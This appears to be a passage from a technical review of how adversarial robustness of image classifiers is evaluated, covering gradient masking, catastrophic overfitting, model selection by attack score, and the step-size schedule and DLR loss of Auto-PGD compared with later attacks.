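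The same gap remains in a much more general result. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, showed that for two-class problems and any set of permitted changes, a learner needs as many examples to become robust as it would need without an attacker, up to a constant factor. Omar Montasser independently proved part of this slightly earlier. In the simplest case, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner draws many random subsets of the training sample, keeping each example with probability one half, then trains a classifier on each subset and takes a majority vote.

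The number of examples depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For networks with millions of weights, this typically exceeds the number of images in CIFAR-10, so the result gives no useful percentage for that dataset. It shows that robustness to worst-case changes need not, in general, require more data. The difficulty is computational, because for each subset the learner calls a procedure that returns a classifier with the smallest possible worst-case error on that subset. The theorem assumes this procedure is available. In practice, people approximate it with adversarial training, which minimizes the loss at the points an attack finds.

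## Why attacks miss adversarial examples that exist

Adversarial training can lower a network's attack error either by leaving few adversarial examples or by leaving many that the attack fails to find. The network's score against that attack is the same in either case. Uesato and colleagues based their account of robustness testing on this ambiguity.

### Obscurity

Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $\ell_\theta$ its loss and $f$ an attack. The true adversarial risk $L$ uses the worst point in the ball, and the surrogate risk $\hat L$ uses the point that the attack returns:

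$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \ell_\theta(x', y)\Big], \qquad \hat L(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(f(x), y)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, f)$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $L$ is the robust error and obscurity is the search gap.

The loss an attack reaches on a picture is never higher than the maximum for that picture, so shortfalls on different pictures can't cancel. A larger test set therefore doesn't remove the downward bias in the estimate.

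Obscurity is as hard to compute as $L$ itself, but a second attack gives a lower bound on it. If attack $g$ reaches a higher average loss than $f$, the obscurity to $f$ is at least the difference. Uesato and colleagues looked for such attacks with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which needs only the network's scores. It draws a list $v$ of random signs, one for each entry of the picture, and estimates the gradient of the margin from two nearby points:

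$$\frac{m(x + \delta v, y) - m(x - \delta v, y)}{2\delta}\, v$$

It averages this over many draws of $v$, takes a step that lowers the margin, and projects back into the ball. Because $\delta$ is a finite distance, the estimate can be informative even where the exact gradient is zero or undefined.

They tested five defences, three of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation and under the strongest attack they found.

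| Defence | Data and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Original kind of attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | under 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

The guided denoiser is a network that cleans each picture before the classifier receives it. It won a 2017 competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks. When its inventors tested it with full access to the classifier, they maximized the loss of the classifier alone, then passed the resulting adversarial examples through the denoiser. But the denoiser is differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues could run PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%.

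SPSA left the adversarially trained network with 51% accuracy, so it was a weaker attack than PGD. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of pictures. This suggests that PGD misses little on such networks, although Uesato and colleagues call the evidence "far from conclusive". Like PGD, SPSA moves in small local steps, so the two attacks may miss some of the same adversarial examples.

### Defences that break the gradient

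A network masks its gradients when they don't help an attack find adversarial examples that still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design causes this. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors claimed that their defences were robust against an attacker who knows the whole network, but none of the nine had certificates. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models their inventors had chosen. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

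**Non-differentiable steps.** Backpropagation multiplies the rates of change of successive operations. If one operation jumps between fixed values, its rate of change is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so the attack has no direction to follow. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues run the real network forwards, but replace the jumping operation with a similar smooth one when they compute the gradient. The resulting directions are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to adversarial examples. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) fell from 50% to 0%. The inventors of the encoding had measured 80% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. The new attack reduced that to 30%, below the result for adversarial training without the encoding.

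**Randomness.** Some defences alter the picture or the network at random each time they run. A gradient computed for one draw may not help against the next. The remedy is to attack the average over the random choices $t$, using the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla f(t(x))\big],$$

so that the attacker can average the gradients of several draws at each step. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units in the network, and its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten draws per step brought its accuracy to 0%. The inventors of random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted a success only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

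**Very deep or repeated computation.** PixelDefend changes a picture piece by piece to make it more probable under a generative model, and then classifies it. Backpropagation through this procedure multiplies a long chain of factors. A thousand factors of 0.9 multiply to about $10^{-46}$, and a thousand factors of 1.1 to about $10^{41}$, so the gradient can be too small or too large to use. An attack with an approximate gradient for the purification step reduced accuracy to 9%, close to what SPSA achieved. Defense-GAN, the defence that was only partly broken, also purifies pictures with a generative model, and the attack succeeded on 45% of them.

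The last two problems often occur together in newer defences. Diffusion purification, for example, adds noise to a picture and then uses a generative model to remove it in many small steps. According to *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing by Talluri (2026), Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests of this method had used incorrect gradients through the many steps and too few random draws. The apparent robustness collapsed once both were corrected.

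### Training that breaks the gradient

An attack can also fail on a smooth network without randomness, because following the exact gradient may lead to a poor local maximum. In the two-entry example of the previous section, PGD from the centre stopped at a loss of 1, although a loss of 2.125 was achievable. Training against a weak attack can unintentionally cause this problem.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains how training against a single-step attack can make that attack miss adversarial examples. The training minimizes the loss at the attack's output, and a flexible network can do this with two very different sets of weights, which the training objective doesn't distinguish. With one set, the maximum loss over the ball is close to zero. With the other, the maximum remains high, but the loss bends so sharply near each picture that one gradient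 step ends at a harmless point.

They found the second kind in an ImageNet network from earlier work. It had been trained with a single-step attack that pushes pictures towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With a budget of 16/256, that attack raised the network's error only from 22.0% to 26.6%. Changes computed for a different, undefended network raised it to 36.3%. Taking a small random step before the gradient step raised it to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for two gradient steps. The network's gradients were longer on average than those of the undefended version, but they pointed in unhelpful directions, so changes computed from them were also less effective against other networks.

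The earlier paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), had already reported that a network trained with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) classified 76.6% of unchanged pictures correctly, but up to 88.7% of attacked ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the change can give the network a clue to the answer. The paper recommended using single-step attacks that do not need the correct label. This stops the leak, but the network that Tramèr and colleagues examined had been trained this way and still showed masking.

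### The collapse of single-step training

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called the most extreme form of this failure "catastrophic overfitting". They trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 8/255$. The network correctly classified 85.18% of unchanged pictures and 0.00% of pictures attacked by PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts.

The change is sudden. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured a similar network after each epoch (pass through the training data). At first, FGSM was a good substitute for PGD, the stronger attack, whose average loss never exceeded FGSM's by more than 5%. Then, around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone who tested only with FGSM would have concluded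 that the network's robustness had doubled, when it had actually disappeared.

Their explanation is a loss of local linearity. FGSM finds the worst point in the box if the gradient is the same throughout it. They measured how nearly this holds by taking the cosine of the angle between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point in its box, then averaging over pictures. A cosine of 1 means the gradients are parallel, and 0 means they are at right angles. The average dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. A network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed too, so depth isn't necessary for this. One of its filters had turned into an edge detector that amplified small amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the average cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

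Wong and colleagues avoided the collapse by starting each FGSM step from a random point in the box, which gave 44% accuracy under PGD, or 46% with a slightly longer step. They suggested that the random start helps because the network then trains on more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD but moving every result to a corner of the box, which removes the variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. The random start also makes the average change smaller, and they found that plain FGSM with a shorter step and no randomness worked as well. At $\epsilon = 10/255$, accuracy under PGD again fell to 0% even with the random start. A penalty that keeps the gradients aligned prevented the collapse at every budget they tried.

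The problem is not limited to FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the same collapse with another one-step attack, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it when training with two-step PGD at larger budgets. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found signs of masking in networks trained with single-step attacks and in two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. But single-step training can succeed. Wong and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with FGSM from random starts and used an exact solver to confirm a robust accuracy of 96.8% at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

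### Choosing a model by its attack score

Researchers often use the same attack to choose the final network. They save many versions during training, test each one with a short PGD run and keep the version with the highest accuracy. That accuracy is the true robust accuracy plus the search gap, so this method favours networks with a large gap as well as robust ones.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, show this happening with one of the most widely used training methods. TRADES minimizes

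$$\text{cross-entropy on } x \;+\; \beta \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

where the second term penalizes any change in the network's predicted probabilities within the ball. In practice, ten steps of PGD stand in for the maximum. The table compares the accuracy of two CIFAR-100 networks trained with identical settings and different random seeds.

| Attack | Ordinary run | Unstable run |
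|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy (part of AutoAttack) | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack, no gradients (part of AutoAttack) | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A researcher who chose by PGD would take the unstable network, which has half the accuracy of the other under AutoAttack.

A run counted as unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight percentage points. With a batch size of 256, seven of ten runs were unstable at $\beta = 3$ and all ten were at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 6$, one of 30 runs across three batch sizes was unstable. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where it occurred in one run in six at $\beta = 1$ and in none at higher values. Lowering the learning rate during training did not prevent it. With $\beta = 1$, accuracy averaged over three runs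 was still 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues think the network overfits to the changes that the training attack produces. As evidence, they point to epochs in which the network was more accurate on attacked training pictures than on unchanged ones, much as in the 2016 work on label leaking. When a masking indicator rose too high, adding noise to a few batches of pictures brought the affected runs back to ordinary results.

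### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients and warned that the list may not cover every case. Some of the signs prove much more than others.

The clearest sign that a gradient attack is missing adversarial examples is that a black-box attack, which uses no gradients of the target network, does better. The black-box attack's successes are real adversarial examples, so the gradient attack must have missed at least the difference between the two success rates. In the unstable TRADES run, this shows that Auto-PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 7% of the pictures. The published results for thermometer encoding showed the same sign, since examples made for another network reduced accuracy to 67% and the inventors' own gradient attack reduced it only to 80%. Normally the gradient attack does better. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry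 and colleagues, seven steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0% when they used the network's own gradients, and to 64.2% when they used those of a separately trained copy. But this normal order doesn't show that a defence works, because both attacks can be weak.

The same reasoning covers two more signs: a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, and random sampling that finds examples a gradient attack missed. In the two-entry example, the network is wrong on about 9% of the disc, so a few dozen random points would almost certainly include an adversarial example. With 3,072 entries, adversarial examples can fill so little of the ball that random sampling misses them, so finding none this way is weak evidence that none exist.

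If extra steps don't reduce accuracy, the attack may have found every adversarial example, or it may be stuck. When extra steps do reduce accuracy, the shorter attack missed some adversarial examples, and the longer one may still be missing many more. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that accuracy falls from FGSM to 20-step PGD and falls again at 100 steps, and presents this as consistent with unmasked gradients. The pattern is consistent with that and rules out the crudest failures, but the paper's AutoAttack results are stronger evidence.

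The remaining signs concern the budget. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so robust error cannot fall as $\epsilon$ grows. If attack error falls, the attack is missing examples at the larger budget. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can submit any picture, including one from another class, so robust error is 100% for any network that doesn't always give the same answer. Here, unusually, the true value is known without a certificate, so any shortfall in attack error is exactly the search gap. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial examples in voting, ran this check on a ResNet-20, a small standard network. With cross-entropy as the loss, every iterative attack fell short of 100% error at $\epsilon = 255/255$, and one left 16% accuracy. *Keep It Real* (2025) used a similar check on defences that compress pictures before classification. PGD with 400 steps and a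 large budget defeated all of them except Hyperprior, whose apparent robustness the paper attributes to masking.

An attack can pass the budget check and still miss adversarial examples at the budget being evaluated. In the two-entry example, PGD started from the centre always ends on the horizontal axis, where the loss equals the radius. It succeeds at any radius above 1.5 but fails at radius 1, even though adversarial examples exist there.

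In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticize the habit of treating the absence of all five signs as proof that gradients are sound. They focus on defences that inject noise into the network, whose robustness can come mainly from gradient obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues themselves said that a test should also include an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the particular defence.

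Other checks examine the path of the search. The indicator that Li and colleagues monitored is the first-order stationary condition. If the attack stopped at $x^k$, it is

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \big\langle x' - x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k) \big\rangle,$$

the further rise in loss that a straight-line approximation predicts within the ball. A large value means that the attack had not settled at a maximum. They also averaged the cosine between the gradient signs at different steps, which is low if the search keeps changing direction. In the unstable runs, both indicators changed sharply within the same epoch, while accuracy under PGD barely moved.

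Good values on both indicators don't show that the attack found the worst point. In the two-entry example, PGD stops where the gradient points straight out of the disc, so the first indicator is exactly 0. Every step has the same direction, so the second is exactly 1. Talluri reports that a screening tool based partly on the first indicator was right about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked networks it missed. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD's path on 3,000 pictures for each of several small networks that classify clothing. The loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially.

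## How Auto-PGD sets its step size and loss

PGD requires a step size and a loss, and a poor choice of either can make a vulnerable network look robust. Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to the common choices of a fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. Their attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), shortens its steps as the search goes on. They also designed a loss for it that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. The user sets only the number of iterations.

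### A step size that adapts

PGD with a long step crosses the ball quickly but overshoots nearby maxima, while a short step climbs reliably but only to a maximum close to where it started. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven fixed step sizes, from $2\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/100$, on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with very short steps, which gave no better final result. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a PGD test was.

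APGD begins with long steps. Each update combines an ordinary PGD step with part of the previous movement, which is called momentum:

$$u = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,(u - x^{(t)}) + (1-\alpha)\,(x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)})\Big)$$

The step size, written $\alpha$ in the formula for plain PGD, is now $\eta$, and $\alpha = 0.75$ is the weight on the new step. The first update has no previous movement to add, so it is a plain PGD step.

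The initial step size is $2\epsilon$, the full width of the range in which an entry may move. A step this long takes every entry with a non-zero gradient to an edge of its range, wherever it started. Momentum shortens these jumps. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 out of 255, with an $\epsilon$ of 8 on the same scale, and the first step takes it to 108. If its gradient then changes sign, plain PGD with the same step size would move it to 92. APGD moves it three quarters of the way there, to 96, and adds a quarter of the previous rise of 8, so it ends at 98.

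APGD decides whether to halve the step only at certain checkpoints. These come closer together as the search goes on. If $a_j$ is the length of the $j$-th interval, as a share of all the iterations, then

$$a_1 = 0.22, \qquad a_{j+1} = \max(a_j - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

The first interval covers 22% of the budget. Each later one is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. A checkpoint that falls between two iterations moves to the later one. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints are 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of them, APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

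1. Fewer than a fraction $\rho = 0.75$ of the updates since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step was not halved at the previous checkpoint, and the search has not improved on its best loss since then.

After halving the step size, Auto-PGD also returns to the point with the highest loss found so far. Shorter steps cover a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to search around the best point.

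Suppose APGD runs for 100 iterations with $\epsilon = 8$ colour levels, so its first step size is 16. At least 17 of the first 22 updates must raise the loss, because 75% of 22 is 16.5. If only 12 do, APGD halves the step to 8 and returns to its best point so far, which it may have found at iteration 15. Of the next 19 updates, at least 15 must raise the loss, and suppose 16 do. At iteration 41, the first condition for halving the step is not met because enough updates raised the loss, and the second is not met because the step was halved at iteration 22. APGD keeps its step of 8 and continues from its current point.

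The second condition matters when the loss keeps rising and falling without passing its earlier best. Suppose that, from iteration 41 to 57, the loss repeatedly rises three times and then drops back to its starting value, never passing its earlier best. Twelve of the 16 updates raise the loss, exactly 75%, so the first condition doesn't apply. The second does, so Auto-PGD halves the step to 4. If a run halves the step at each of the first seven checkpoints, its last steps are an eighth of a colour level long.

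In the experiment with seven fixed step sizes, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with the same momentum for every budget from 25 to 1,000 iterations, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first but finished higher, because the checkpoints place the earliest halving of the step size at iteration 6 of 25 but at iteration 220 of 1,000.

### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

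A better step size is useless if the gradient is zero. Write $p_j$ for the probability that the network assigns to class $j$, which is $e^{f_j}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x f_y + \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\, \nabla_x f_j$$

Following the gradient lowers the correct score and raises the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, $1-p_y$ and all the other $p_j$ are close to zero, and so is the whole gradient.

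A network can be this certain without being any more robust. Multiplying all its scores by the same positive constant leaves their order unchanged, so every picture keeps its label and every adversarial example remains one. The probabilities, however, can change enormously. Take a picture with scores 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct:

| Scores multiplied by | Probability of the correct class | Carlini–Wagner loss | DLR loss |
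|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.86 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 10 | $1 - 2 \times 10^{-9}$ | −20 | −0.5 |
| 100 | $1 - 10^{-87}$ | −200 | −0.5 |

The last two columns belong to losses explained below. With exact arithmetic, the sign of a tiny gradient would still give the right direction. But networks usually run in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$. At a factor of 100, every term of the gradient becomes exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays where it is. At a factor of 10, only part of the gradient is lost. Single precision can store $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but it rounds $1 - 2 \times 10^{-9}$ to 1. So $p_y$ becomes 1 and the term that lowers the correct class's score disappears. The terms for the other classes survive, although their weights add up to the same tiny amount. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast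 Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) had already pointed out that PGD gets stuck in this way.

To measure the effect on a real defence, Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 network that Matan Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 and divided its scores by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For each divisor, they attacked 1,000 test images with 100 iterations of PGD at $\epsilon = 0.031$. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to restore the gradient and give a much lower robust accuracy.

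Tests on the full test set show how completely the search had stopped. The network classified 81.30% of unchanged pictures correctly. With cross-entropy, APGD and six versions of PGD with different step sizes and momentum settings all left accuracy at exactly 78.94%. With a loss computed directly from the scores, APGD reduced accuracy to about 40%.

Scores that are too small cause a different problem. In the first row of the table, the three wrong classes have probabilities of about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. The gradient therefore pushes all three up almost equally, although the second class is by far the closest to overtaking the correct one. GAIRAT, a defence that weights training pictures by how close they are to a class boundary, had looked robust when tested with PGD. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) defeated it by multiplying the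 scores by 10 before computing the probabilities, which gave the attack a stronger gradient.

Even at a sensible scale, a higher cross-entropy doesn't always mean that the attack is closer to success, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class and not on whether another class has a higher one. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the next class 20.24%, so the model still classifies the image correctly. In the second, the correct class has 34.74%, but a wrong class has 57.45%, so the model is fooled. The cross-entropy loss is 1.196 for the first and 1.057 for the second, so an attack that keeps the point with the highest loss would keep the first version and discard the one that fools the model.

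### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used in 2017, is simply minus the margin:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}} = -f_y(x) + \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x) = -m(x, y)$$

The loss is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. Its gradient doesn't contain probabilities, so it doesn't vanish when the network is confident. But the loss scales with the scores, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling of the scores could in principle mask its gradient too.

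Their own loss divides by another difference between scores. (Researchers call the scores "logits", hence the name.) Let $f_{(1)} \ge f_{(2)} \ge f_{(3)} \ge \dots$ be the scores in descending order. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = -\frac{f_y - \max_{j \ne y} f_j}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}$$

For the scores 5, 3, 1 and 0, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying every score by 100 gives $-200/400$, which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the loss unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the answer is right and is positive when it is wrong.

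A drawback of the denominator is that the search can spend part of its effort lowering the score of a class that doesn't affect the prediction. If the third score in the example falls from 1 to 0, the loss rises from −0.5 to −0.4, but the margin is still 2. Croce and Hein see some benefit in this, because the loss favours points where two classes have similar scores and the third is well below them.

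In the targeted form, the attacker chooses a wrong class $t$ and tries to raise its score above the correct one:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}^{t} = -\frac{f_y - f_t}{f_{(1)} - \big(f_{(3)} + f_{(4)}\big)/2}$$

The denominator had to change because the target class may have the third-highest score. With the original denominator, the loss for that target would be $-(5-1)/(5-1) = -1$, and it would stay at −1 for any scores in the same order, so its gradient would be zero. With the new denominator, the loss is $-4/4.5$, or about −0.89, and it rises as the target's score gets closer to the correct class's score.

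Targeting makes the attack try classes that it might otherwise never reach. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, APGD with nine targets gave a lower accuracy than untargeted APGD on 35 of 36 networks, in one case 35.93% instead of 48.41%. The comparison slightly favours the targeted version because it had nine runs per image, while the untargeted version had five. On MNIST, the untargeted version did better on six of nine networks.

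### APGD against PGD on 43 networks

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 networks from published defences, all intended to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes. They ran six versions of PGD, using step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. PGD with momentum and a step size of $\epsilon/4$ was the best of the six on average, whichever loss it used.

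| Loss | Networks on which APGD beat all six | Average robust accuracy, best PGD version | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 37 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

APGD's advantage in practice is larger than the counts show, because PGD's result here is the best of six versions on each network. A researcher who ran only one version would not know in advance which to choose.

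The table also shows that the loss matters more than the step rule. APGD lowered the average by one or two points for each loss, while replacing cross-entropy with the CW or DLR loss lowered it by about four to five and a half. At the extreme, APGD left one CIFAR-10 network with 85.58% accuracy when it used cross-entropy and less than 1% with either of the other losses. The choice between CW and DLR is less clear. DLR gave the lower average, and on one network the CW loss left 21 points more accuracy than DLR did. DLR was never worse by more than five points, but it was the weaker choice on the Atzmon network, where it left about 44% accuracy and the CW loss left about 40%.

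Plain PGD clearly beat APGD mostly on defences that mask gradients, where the best step size was usually the largest one, $2\epsilon$. With cross-entropy, plain PGD at this step size reduced the accuracy of Feature Scatter to 57.31%, while APGD reduced it only to 62.03%. For Adversarial Interpolation, PGD reached 62.52% and APGD 69.36%. Both defences had also shown signs of masking in other tests. A plain PGD step of $2\epsilon$ moves the search from one corner of the box to another, which Croce and Hein compare to an informed random search. On a bumpy loss surface, this can work better than increasing the loss gradually. But $2\epsilon$ is a poor choice in general. On a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, it left 46.46% accuracy, while $\epsilon/4$ left 44.83% and APGD 44.56%.

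No choice of loss or step size helps if the gradient carries little information. For example, the k-winners-take-all defence makes the network's output jump as the picture changes. The defended network kept more than 31% accuracy against APGD under all three losses, but a long search without gradients reduced its accuracy to 8% on a sample of 500 pictures.

Most recent networks have gradients that an attack can use, and the adaptive step helps less on these. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 29 highly ranked RobustBench networks in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. With cross-entropy, switching from PGD to APGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.41 points on any network. With APGD, switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy by an average of 1.9 points on the ten CIFAR-10 networks, but DLR was the weaker loss on seven of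 the eleven ImageNet networks.

### Later single attacks

Several newer attacks still use gradient search but improve on APGD by changing the loss, the step direction or the set they search.

One way to repair cross-entropy is to rescale the scores before computing it. A loss called MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", divides all scores by the gap between the top two. The scores 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and multiplying them by 100 first would give the same result. The correct class then has a probability of 0.63, far from the values at which rounding causes problems. Unlike DLR, the loss takes every class into account.

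MIFPE used a gap of 1 without theoretical justification. Yu, Xu and colleagues derived a better value in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Until the attack succeeds, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to the gap $t$ times $1 - p_y$. Increasing $t$ drives $1 - p_y$ towards zero, so the product peaks at an intermediate gap, where the relative rounding error is smallest. With two classes, the product is $t/(1+e^t)$, which peaks at about $t = 1.28$. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting loss, T-MIFPE, produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, CW, DLR and the original MIFPE.

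Xie and colleagues instead use the margin between probabilities, $\max_{j \neq y} p_j - p_y$, as the loss. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one leading away from the correct class and one towards the most probable wrong class. With PGD or APGD, this loss gave a robust accuracy 0.03 to 1.56 points lower than the best of cross-entropy, CW and DLR, and 1.22 points lower on average on ImageNet. Their complete attack, PMA, first optimizes one of the two probabilities and then the difference. It reduced robust accuracy by about 1.1 points more than APGD with DLR on the CIFAR-10 networks and about 2.4 points more on ImageNet.

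They left MIFPE out of their comparison of losses and included it only in a later table of complete attacks. In that table, PGD with MIFPE left a lower accuracy than PGD with the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks. Much of PMA's success therefore comes from its two-stage search, and MIFPE may well be the better loss.

Liu and colleagues also split the search into stages. Their attack, SDM, first lowers the probability of the correct class. Each later stage lowers the probability of one class, beginning with the second most probable, so that the leading wrong class can gain. With 1,000 steps for each attack, SDM's average error rate was 2.80 points higher than that of APGD with cross-entropy and 1.57 points higher than that of APGD with DLR. The average covers five kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes.

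PMA and SDM both rely on probabilities, so their gradients can also vanish when the network is extremely confident. This did little harm on the networks in these tests, where cross-entropy worked reasonably well. On a network like Atzmon's, both attacks would probably stall unless someone rescaled the scores first.

Other attacks change the direction of the step. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) introduced ACG, which keeps APGD's rule for halving the step but adds the previous search direction to each new gradient, scaled by a coefficient that depends on how much the gradient has just changed. ACG moves further between iterations than APGD, and it succeeded more often. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, found that this coefficient sometimes reached about 500,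 so the new gradient had little effect and the search repeated its last direction. Their version, ReACG, reduces the coefficient when this happens, and its success rate was roughly 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points higher than APGD's. ReACG did better on more than 90% of 30 networks, but APGD did better on one CIFAR-10 defence that combines two networks, leaving 69.42% accuracy compared with 70.10% for ReACG with the CW loss.

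Yamamura and colleagues also used an automatic search to choose new constants for the checkpoints. The new constants put the checkpoints at iterations 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94 of 100, so the attack takes long steps for about twice as many iterations. In ReACG, this changed robust accuracy by no more than 0.21 points on any of five networks. APGD's original constants, which Croce and Hein set by hand, therefore don't seem to weaken it much.

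The constraint relaxation attack in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the search temporarily leave the ball. It runs for 150 iterations per target class and halves its step size every 30, regardless of progress. For the first ten iterations of each 30-iteration block, it searches a ball enlarged by the current step size, and later in the block it briefly shrinks the ball by the same amount. After every iteration, it clips the current point to the original ball and tests whether the clipped point is an adversarial example, so every example it reports is within the threat model.

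On two CIFAR-10 networks, this attack reduced accuracy to 67.55% and 67.21%. APGD with DLR reduced it to 67.78% and 67.35%, using about nine times as many gradient computations per image. When Pan and colleagues removed only the enlargement, accuracy rose by 0.12 to 0.27 points on six networks, so the enlargement contributes about as much as the attack's entire lead over APGD. Their results also show that a search that halves its step on a fixed schedule can beat one that decides when to halve it based on progress.

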